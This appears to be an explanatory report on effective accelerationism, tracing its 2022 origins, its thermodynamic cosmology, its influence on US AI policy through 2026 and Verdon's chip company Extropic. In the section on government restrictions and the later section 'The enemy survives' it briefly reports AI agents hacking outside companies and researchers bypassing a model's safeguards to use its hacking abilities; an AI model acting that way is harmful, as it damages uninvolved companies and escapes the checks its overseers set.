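# Effective accelerationism (e/acc) after 2024: how its ideas spread while its name faded

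## What e/acc was when it peaked

Effective accelerationism, written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter (now X) in 2022. Its supporters want technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence, to go as fast as possible, and they want governments to leave it alone. The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many EA members treat preventing an AI catastrophe as a priority. The name also borrows from the older accelerationism of the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as an autonomous force remaking society. E/acc was most visible in the last three months of 2023.

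### From joke to movement

Early in the Covid pandemic, a handful of pseudonymous Twitter users, many of them engineers at large technology companies, began holding late-night voice discussions on the site about where civilization was heading. In May 2022 four of them, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter that contains the earliest known reference to e/acc. Jezos announced the new ideology on Twitter the same month. He later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay by Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis.

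In a Twitter discussion in early 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), e/acc founder Jezos recalled that they had wanted to troll EA and that a friend called Zesty came up with the name. His co-founder Bayeslord called it a "joke label" for beliefs that many people already held. He added that they had written little because they were busy, and that this had left critics little to attack. The investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also took part and wondered whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist. He thought the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, so society should push technology and growth as hard as it could. Jezos agreed that this was e/acc.

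In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, Andreessen (2023) argued that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, and that free markets organise it best because buyers and sellers have relevant knowledge that never reaches a central planner. He wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was "a form of murder". He declared a belief in "accelerationism" but never used the label e/acc. The manifesto's link to e/acc is its closing list of "patron saints", which begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. The next day Fortune (2023) called the text an effective-accelerationist manifesto, and objected that risk management and tech ethics, which Andreessen lists among his enemies, could help define the path to his goals.

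By then, well-known people were putting the label in their profiles. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, named Andreessen and Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The New Atlantis also lists Chris Prucha of Notion, Ciaran Lee of Intercom and the science investor Jim O'Neill as interested figures, though only some of them used the label.

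On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Some board members had ties to EA, and e/acc supporters saw the firing as an attempt to slow AI by "doomers", their name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" The supporters were probably wrong about the motive. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* cites a person familiar with the board's thinking who said that existential risk had played little role; the directors mainly feared that Altman was escaping their oversight. Whether the supporters were right made little difference to the movement. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates its entry into the mainstream to Altman's removal and return.

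Two weeks later Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A voice analysis by forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match. Forbes published the story against Verdon's will, saying it was in the public interest. Verdon then began giving interviews under his own name, which publicly tied the movement to his chip company, Extropic. That same December, about eighteen months after e/acc began as a joke, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo warned a defence conference against applying the movement's attitude to AI.

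### Four things under one name

By this time, "e/acc" meant at least four things: a cosmology, in which life and intelligence exist to use ever more energy; a policy programme of no AI regulation, many competing AIs, open models and abundant energy; opposition to AI safety and effective altruism; and a label that anyone could add to a profile. The founders did not separate these parts, but this report does because some people took one without the rest. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist whom Dodds interviewed, supported e/acc as a way of solving problems "here and now" and had no interest in its theology.

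### The cosmology

The theology, if that is the word, starts from real physics. Consider a small system that exchanges heat with its surroundings at temperature T. A theorem of the physicist Gavin Crooks compares the probability that the system follows some path with the probability that it follows the same path backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat released during the change and k is Boltzmann's constant. A change that releases a lot of heat is therefore very unlikely to be reversed. Jeremy England, also a physicist, built on this to suggest that matter under a steady outside drive, such as sunlight, tends to drift into arrangements that absorb and dissipate energy well, because the steps leading there are hard to reverse. He calls this process dissipative adaptation and offers it as a partial explanation of how life began. Dodds describes the theory as novel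 but contested.

Jezos and bayeslord, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a newsletter post of 10 July 2022, take it a good deal further. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter rearranges itself so as to extract energy from its environment and to preserve and copy its own form.
2. Futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy are exponentially more probable.
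3. Life copies itself because more copies use up free energy faster; evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
4. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it finds patterns that lead an organism to resources.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, and so is itself a form of intelligence.
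6. Higher intelligence will win more resources, and most free energy lies beyond the Earth, so intelligence must eventually move to non-biological hardware and spread outward.
7. People should therefore help the process along, and follow the "will of the universe".

Verdon measures this progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power they use. A Type I civilization commands the energy available on its planet, Type II that of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilization using P watts scores (log₁₀P − 6)/10. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives 0.73. Andreessen's manifesto does not mention the scale but calls for a thousandfold increase in energy use. Multiplying the world's present total by a thousand would raise the score to 1.03, just past Type I. Raising it by another full point would require ten billion times as much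 power again.

Even setting morals aside, "exponentially more probable" is a much stronger claim than Crooks's theorem supports. The theorem compares a path with its own reverse, not with rival futures, and a future that would dissipate far more energy may be unreachable.

Even if all the physical claims are true, it follows only that energy-hungry intelligence is likely to spread, not that anyone ought to help it. Philosophers call the step from what happens in nature to what is good the naturalistic fallacy. A reader illustrated the point in a comment under the newsletter with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The *Notes* make this step by changing terms. Early in the argument, life converts free energy into entropy, but when the *Notes* state the movement's aim, civilization converts free energy into "utility".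 Entropy is a physical quantity that nobody has a reason to want more of as such, while utility is by definition worth having, and nothing in the thermodynamics justifies substituting one for the other.

A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that supporters tend to answer that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. The critic is hostile to e/acc, but Mother Jones also found that fans treat acceleration as both morally good and inevitable. These claims are hard to reconcile. If acceleration is inevitable, regulators cannot stop it and supporters have no need to fight them. If regulators can stop or delay it, supporters have to explain why delay would be bad, and they cannot derive that from the second law of thermodynamics.

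A better version of the argument states the missing premise that more consciousness in the universe is better than less. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, attributes this view to Verdon and infers that he cannot be indifferent to a murderous AI, which would leave less consciousness behind. That is a fair inference, but the moral case then rests on the value of consciousness instead of on physics, so it depends on whether the machines that succeed us would be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord address this in one line, claiming without evidence that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage.

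The same text disclaims any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which alarmed outsiders most. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) interpreted e/acc's aim as machines replacing humanity and driving it extinct. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who organised an e/acc gathering, told Dodds that the right word was evolution. Andreessen's manifesto did the most to make e/acc famous, but it rejects this position, the most distinctive part of the movement's founding doctrine. Andreessen argues from growth and markets instead, and writes that machines work for us and people remain the masters of technology.

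### The programme, and the answer on risk

In policy terms, e/acc mostly opposed restrictions. In the diyhpl.us transcript, Jezos called for an end to "neutering your models", to censorship and to regulation of who can do what. In the same discussion Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, was delighted that somebody had leaked a model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run it, and wanted more leaks. Andreessen added a call for nuclear fission now and fusion later. None of this included a draft law or a plan for an agency, and even The New Atlantis conceded that e/acc was not yet "a prescriptive movement with an agenda".

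E/acc did have an argument about AI risk that doesn't depend on its cosmology. Jezos and bayeslord base it on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulation slows adaptation because it makes everyone behave alike, which reduces variance. They add that a central controller sees only part of a chaotic system and works from a crude model of it, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads down through it. On this view, many AIs competing in a market would correct one another's faults sooner than any regulator could. Verdon's favourite example was Covid policy, where China applied one approach to the whole country while American states tried different rules and could learn from the results.

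The case against central planning is old and has considerable historical support, but it has two weaknesses when applied to AI catastrophe. First, Fisher's theorem concerns whatever reproduces best, and an AI product can spread because it sells well while harming people who never bought it. Second, a good average outcome doesn't help if one bad variant can do irreversible damage to everybody. American states could learn from each other's mistakes because none of those mistakes ended the experiment. Verdon partly conceded this point when he said that more variance brings more potential for downside as well as upside. The LessWrong commenter correctly identifies the crux as whether one believes that markets alone will make AI behave well. The founders did not oppose all safety work. Bayeslord called making AI reliable "valuable work" and said he was tired of hearing otherwise.

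Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, shares e/acc's distrust of central control but proposes an alternative, d/acc. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, agreed with Andreessen that delay is very harmful, but held that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed and that we cannot rely on profit to set that direction. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expands the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". E/acc would speed up everything, while d/acc would especially speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as open-source vaccines and secure software, without giving a central authority more power. Buterin objects that where attack is easier than defence, decentralisation alone leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes power and keeps it permanently.

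### The opponent and the badge

The quarrel with AI safety gave e/acc most of its energy. EA began around 2009 with a focus on global poverty, but many of its leading figures and funders had since turned to the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such dangers, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Verdon believed that the people who wanted to slow AI ("decels") were the same people who wanted to control others, and he repeatedly called EA a "death cult".

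Some of this was about the standing of engineers more than about AI. In the years after 2016, technology workers kept hearing that their industry damaged democracy and children's minds, and Verdon said he wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and a critic of e/acc, also told Dodds that it comforted highly paid researchers who were automating away other people's jobs. The philosopher Émile P. Torres thought the two sides of the dispute were closely related, since both expected godlike machines and neglected harms such as algorithmic bias.

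People could call themselves e/acc without accepting any of this. Palladium noted in November 2023 that it had become fashionable in Silicon Valley to brand oneself with e/acc, and Studio Dirt quoted a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people". According to a contributor to *What is up with e/acc*, another LessWrong discussion, most of e/acc was apolitical, liked new technology, and thought a rogue AI very unlikely. No one has counted how many people with "e/acc" in their profiles had read the *Notes* or agreed with them. By Bayeslord's account, the founders had been too busy to spell out the doctrine at length, so agreeing with it was hardly a condition of using the label.

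E/acc also had no formal organization to join. Malcolm Collins, a leader of the pronatalist movement, which wants higher birth rates, looked to e/acc for allies and told Dodds that it did not seem to have "conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that". That was one outsider's impression, and the same article reports a gathering of about 65 people, a merchandise shop, and a San Francisco rave that Extropic co-sponsored, with the pop star Grimes as DJ. But he was right about the lack of formal structure. E/acc had a newsletter, some Twitter accounts and a party, with no equivalent of EA's foundations, which had billions of dollars behind them. Since e/acc had no members to lose or foundation to go bankrupt, anyone who wants to show that it later died has to look at who still used the name and who still held the views.

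## How e/acc positions entered US politics, and where they were reversed

In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz announced on their firm's podcast that they were backing Donald Trump for president. They complained about a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency companies, and its approach to AI. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Republican platform, released a week before the podcast, already promised to repeal that order, so the party did not need the investors, still less e/acc, to persuade it on AI.

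After the election Trump hired from the same circle. On 5 December 2024 he named David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had held a fundraiser for him in San Francisco, as White House "czar" for AI and crypto. On 22 December he named Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as senior policy adviser on AI. Within days the activist Laura Loomer and other Trump supporters attacked Krishnan for wanting to lift caps on green cards for skilled immigrants. The dispute was an early sign that Trump's investor and populist supporters agreed on little besides backing him.

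The best-documented link between e/acc and this group is Andreessen, who had listed the movement's founders first among his "patron saints" and whose former partner now advised the president. Jim O'Neill, another investor whom The New Atlantis had listed as interested in e/acc, became deputy secretary of health. These links show acquaintance and shared taste, but not that any official changed a policy because of something Beff Jezos wrote. People with money in AI companies also have a simpler, financial reason to dislike AI regulation.

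### The Paris speech and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the new policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suggested that when large incumbents ask for safety rules, people should check whether those rules favour the incumbents.

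An e/acc supporter could have agreed with all of that, but Vance may have picked up the point about incumbents in venture capital, where he had once worked and where it was common. Other parts of the speech fit e/acc badly. Vance promised to keep American workers at the centre of AI policy and rejected the idea that AI would inevitably replace them, whereas the founders of e/acc had said they had no particular loyalty to biological life.

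The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed on 23 July 2025. It called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", favoured open-weight models, and proposed faster permits for data centres and power plants. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding. These positions are close to e/acc's, but the plan also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. It backed research on controlling AI systems, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and tighter enforcement of chip export controls. The administration wanted speed in order to beat China, which gave it reasons to inspect and restrict AI that e/acc supporters did not share.

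### The fight over state laws

The coalition's main legislative goal became preemption, which is federal action that stops states from enforcing their own AI laws. The idea also has a history outside e/acc. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation in 2024, and Congress had barred new state taxes on internet access in 1998.

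The first attempt was a clause in the House version of Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill because of it, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

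The Senate's special budget procedure allows only provisions that affect spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop it. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who saw it as a gift to technology companies. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitation, agreed on a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment striking the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis against. The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who favoured preemption gained nothing by voting for it once the compromise had collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium.

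The second attempt at preemption never reached a vote. On 18 November 2025 Trump called for one federal standard instead of fifty state regimes, and House leaders explored adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Republicans including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objected. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill would not include preemption.

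Trump signed an executive order instead on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Its stated policy is a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The main provisions were these:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce.
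- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to identify state laws that he considered onerous. States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- Sacks and the president's science adviser were to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The draft was to leave alone state laws on child safety, on most data-centre infrastructure and on the state's own use of AI.

ArcaMax describes the measure as an order "to help quash" state AI safety laws. The order could not repeal those laws itself, because a president lacks that power. Later that month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

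Preemption is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's praise for American states that tried different Covid rules. A single national rulebook removes that kind of variety, and the Republican governors were closer to his argument than the White House was. A supporter can reply that the variety worth protecting is among companies and models, and that fifty sets of rules would reduce it. That may be true, but trade associations have made the same argument about compliance costs for a century.

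### The coalition and its quarrels

The pro-AI coalition agrees on little apart from opposing broad regulation of AI. Venture capitalists want light rules that startups can afford to follow, one national standard, and freedom to build on open models. Meta, which has released the weights of many of its models, shares the interest in open models and set up its own super PACs for state elections. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Companies that build data centres and power stations want quick permits and grid connections, and their opponents are mostly local residents worried about land, water and electricity bills.

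The sharpest disagreement is over selling chips to China. Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used to train AI, wants to sell them there, and China hawks in both parties want to stop it. The administration has sided with each in turn. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and in December agreed to let a stronger chip, the H200, go to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Sacks defended sales abroad by arguing that the world should depend on American technology. The hawks want to speed up American AI and consider slowing China just as important. E/acc's cosmology supports neither side, because it treats who captures the energy as irrelevant.

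### What the money bought

Leading the Future, the coalition's largest super PAC network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain AI superiority (Fortune, 2025). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. Public First, a network that favours stronger safeguards, opposed Leading the Future with significant backing from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

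The White House disliked Leading the Future's habit of supporting Democrats as well as Republicans. Innovation Council Action, launched in March 2026 under Taylor Budowich, a former Trump deputy chief of staff, was meant to solve this problem by spending $100 million on Trump's AI agenda. Sacks endorsed it. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group would score lawmakers on their support for the president's agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back. Nearly three months after the launch, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of election spending by the group. An officer had filed to dissolve it in April but revoked the filing 11 minutes later. A video it had made about American AI companies had 15 views. As a nonprofit, the group does not have to disclose its donors, and it may have spent money on things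 other than elections, so the missing records do not prove that the $100 million never existed.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could count this as a victory and a warning to other legislators, but it had hardly gained an ally in Congress, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

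After that the industry grew cautious. A few days before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where the Republican Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's support for Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million in AI money. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank and still wanted a national rulebook that overrides state laws.

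AI super PACs of every kind spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million figure that circulated after the election includes about $170 million of cryptocurrency money, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The accelerationist side was not alone in its losses, since Public First also backed Republicans who lost. Democrats won control of Congress, and Republicans could have lost for many reasons. The ballot measures on data centres held the same night are more direct evidence of public opinion, and voters rejected the data centres in 40 of 41. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats.

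### The government starts to restrict models

By then the administration no longer left decisions about releasing models to companies alone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit access to a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), this alarmed officials and led the White House to reverse course and support some safety measures. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to submit models for testing before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this kind of testing to the Biden administration, whose AI policy Trump had promised to undo.

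Sacks gave up the post of czar in 2026 but remained a Trump adviser. The capabilities of Mythos are enough to explain the change of policy without his departure. The change also met a setback in May, when Trump backed away from an expected order on advanced models over concerns about regulation, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

He signed a version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. Section 3(c) adds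 that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a wary accelerationist could have accepted the order.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department did something much closer to licensing. It sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Another company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic as calling the directive "a misunderstanding".

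Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two sources of authority that Commerce cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter stretched both powers. The directive covered every foreigner, although the regulation concerns particular countries. People who type questions into a model also receive only answers, not its weights or code, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 the department had treated remote use of software as something other than an export.

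Commerce's best reply would be that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. The essay also points out that Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a control category for model weights. That rule, discarded as a burden on innovation, was a better tool than the one the administration used later. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

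OpenAI, by contrast, staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, opening it on 26 June to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and it had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models. But the request was hard to refuse, because the government had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

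The restrictions did not last long. Commerce exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that the department ended the directive on 30 June. By 8 July the administration had lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 after CAISI tested it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Neither episode left a standing rule. The June order, with its voluntary scheme and its disclaimer of licensing, remains in place as of December 2026, as do CAISI's testing agreements. Withdrawing the directive did not settle whether Commerce had the power to issue it, so developers cannot rule out receiving such a letter. Biden's order, which the investors had found intolerable, asked for reports but never took a model off the market.

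### The enemy survives

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Altman, called for slower development after AI agents had hacked outside companies. Trump answered that "the whole thing is a hoax" and that robots would not be taking over. His answer conflicted less with the June measures than it seems to, because those dealt with people using AI to break into computers and with foreigners getting hold of it. Trump was dismissing the idea that AI might escape human control altogether, and on that point the administration still held the position e/acc had held in 2023.

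The Trump administration had also adopted e/acc's hostility to effective altruism. "Americanism, not effective altruism," the Department of War posted on X in mid-September, adding that the United States would continue to be "AI DOMINANT". Its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*) and suggested that an Anthropic researcher's much-publicised resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (cited in Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

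Verdon had been calling EA a "death cult" three years earlier. His attacks sounded similar, but his reasons were different. In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) report on a memo they obtained that was circulating in the White House that month. In it, an outside political adviser to Trump accuses effective altruists of preferring foreigners to citizens, "shrimp over families", and "possible machine minds over Americans". These objections are nationalist and socially conservative, whereas e/acc objected that EA held back growth and intelligence. The charge about machine minds would apply at least as well to e/acc's own founders.

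## Verdon's chip company, Extropic

Guillaume Verdon's company, Extropic, is his own attempt to speed up AI. It designs processors that use the random electrical noise in transistors, which ordinary computers spend energy suppressing. Verdon co-founded it in June 2022, a month after the first e/acc newsletter, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Extropic gets US$75M from U.S. government for more efficient chips*. Briefly's *Extropic Aims to Disrupt the Data Center Bonanza*, a summary of a WIRED report, names his co-founder as Trevor McCourt, who had also worked on quantum computing at Google. Extropic's investors include Tobi Lütke of Shopify and Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang of the Canadian AI company Cohere.

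### From superconductors to ordinary transistors

Extropic raised $14.1 million in its seed round, and its first prototype was a superconducting processor, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors*. Superconducting circuits must stay extremely cold, which rules them out for most everyday uses. The company later switched to ordinary silicon transistors. One engineer-minded sceptic criticised the switch as a retreat from the company's early claims in *Extropic is building thermodynamic computing hardware*, a Hacker News discussion started by vyrotek. It was a retreat, but it also made the plan more practical, because existing chip factories can make the new circuits.

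Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* dates the company's first silicon chip, X0, to early 2025. Extropic built X0, a test chip with a small family of random circuits, to check its models of transistor noise. Later that year it introduced XTR-0, a desktop system that connects X0 chips to a conventional processor and to an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure. Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) describes X0 as "too small" to be commercially useful. The company has since built dozens of XTR-0 systems. Briefly lists AI laboratories, weather-modelling startups and representatives of several governments among those with early access to the chip.

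Extropic presented a much larger chip, Z1, in the summer of 2026. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) describes a chip less than 12 millimetres across that draws under one watt and has 269,568 pbits (probabilistic bits, explained below), each connected directly to sixteen others. The company had by then finished the design and sent it for manufacture, and it plans to offer early access in 2027. It wants to sell Z1 as a small stick with two chips and as a server card with sixteen. It also plans a cluster of a billion pbits, which would take about 3,700 chips, or some 230 cards, followed by Z1.5, a revised Z1 to be made in an American factory.

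### How the chip draws samples

A generative AI model produces output by sampling from a probability distribution. An image model, for example, has learned a distribution in which pictures like its training data are likely and random static is unlikely. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for AI, draws samples by doing a great deal of exact arithmetic. Extropic's thermodynamic sampling unit (TSU) uses physical randomness to do much of the sampling instead.

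Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) starts with a single pbit, a circuit whose output voltage jumps between a high and a low level because of noise in its transistors. A control voltage sets how much of the time the output spends at each level. The formulas are simplest when the two levels are written as +1 and −1.

Now take a whole grid of pbits and write s for the list of their values. The user programs a bias h_i for each pbit, which pushes it towards +1 or −1, and a coupling J_ij for each connected pair, which makes the two tend to agree (if positive) or disagree (if negative). These numbers define an energy for every possible state of the grid:

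E(s) = −(sum over pairs of J_ij s_i s_j) − (sum over i of h_i s_i)

This "energy" is a score and has nothing to do with the electricity the chip uses. The chip's job is to produce each state with a probability that falls as its score rises:

P(s) is proportional to exp(−E(s)/T)

The temperature, T, controls how much more likely the chip is to be in a low-energy state than a high-energy one. Calculating these probabilities directly would require adding up a term for every possible state. The number of states for a grid of 4,900 pbits, the size Extropic used in its experiments, has 1,476 digits.

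A standard algorithm called Gibbs sampling gets round this by updating one pbit at a time while its neighbours hold still. Set T = 1 and let I be the total push on pbit i, which is h_i plus the sum of J_ij s_j over its neighbours. The state with s_i = +1 has an energy lower by 2I than the state with s_i = −1, so it is exp(2I) times as likely. The probability of +1 is therefore

P(s_i = +1) = 1/(1 + exp(−2I))

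Suppose a pbit has no bias and a single neighbour, with a coupling of 0.5. When the neighbour is at +1, I = 0.5 and the pbit goes to +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. When the neighbour is at −1, the probability drops to about 0.27. If the two keep updating in turn, they will have the same value about 73 per cent of the time, although each is at +1 half the time.

On the chip, the sequence runs like this:

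1. Wires bring the neighbours' current values to a pbit.
2. A small circuit, such as a network of resistors, adds them up with the programmed weights to give I.
3. The resulting voltage sets the odds of the pbit, and noise decides the outcome.
4. The cell stores the new value, which its neighbours will use in their turn.

Pbits that share no connection can update at the same time. In a checkerboard layout, all the black squares update together, then all the white ones, however large the board. After enough rounds, the pattern on the grid is a fair sample from the distribution. Because each cell stores and processes its own value, the chip also saves much of the energy that conventional processors use to move data to and from memory.

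It is hard to know how many rounds are enough. Real data comes in clumps, such as many photographs of dogs and many of aeroplanes, with almost nothing in between. A model that fits such data well therefore has deep valleys of low energy separated by high ridges, and a sampler that starts among the dogs may take exponentially long to reach the aeroplanes. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution borrowed from the diffusion models that many image generators use. It chains several small energy models together. The first receives pure noise, and each model removes a little of it and passes the result on. Because no single model has to turn pure noise into a finished picture, each has a gentler energy landscape and settles faster.

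### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Extropic's best-known number comes from the same paper, whose authors nearly all work at the company and include Verdon. The paper states that a TSU could match GPUs on a simple image benchmark "using approximately 10,000 times less energy". This figure is a projection, since no TSU generated the images.

Jelinčič and colleagues trained their chained model on a GPU that simulated the planned chip. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, which they reduced to pure black and white. They scored the results with a standard statistical measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Most of the simulated grids were 70 by 70 pbits, and the longest chain had eight grids.

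The team then estimated the energy per image by multiplying the number of steps in the chain, the rounds of sampling per step, the number of pbits, and the energy of one update. Eight steps, 250 rounds, 4,900 pbits and about 2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per update give about 20 billionths of a joule. The first three factors come from the simulation, but the energy per update is the weak point. The team had built and measured its random-bit circuit in the laboratory, and it used the manufacturer's transistor models to simulate that circuit's energy use. For the biasing circuit, the clock and the communication between cells, it relied on physical reasoning. For the GPU, it counted the arithmetic operations and divided by the efficiency in the maker's specification, which understates the GPU's energy use. The team calls the result a "reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate", which is probably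 right for this task.

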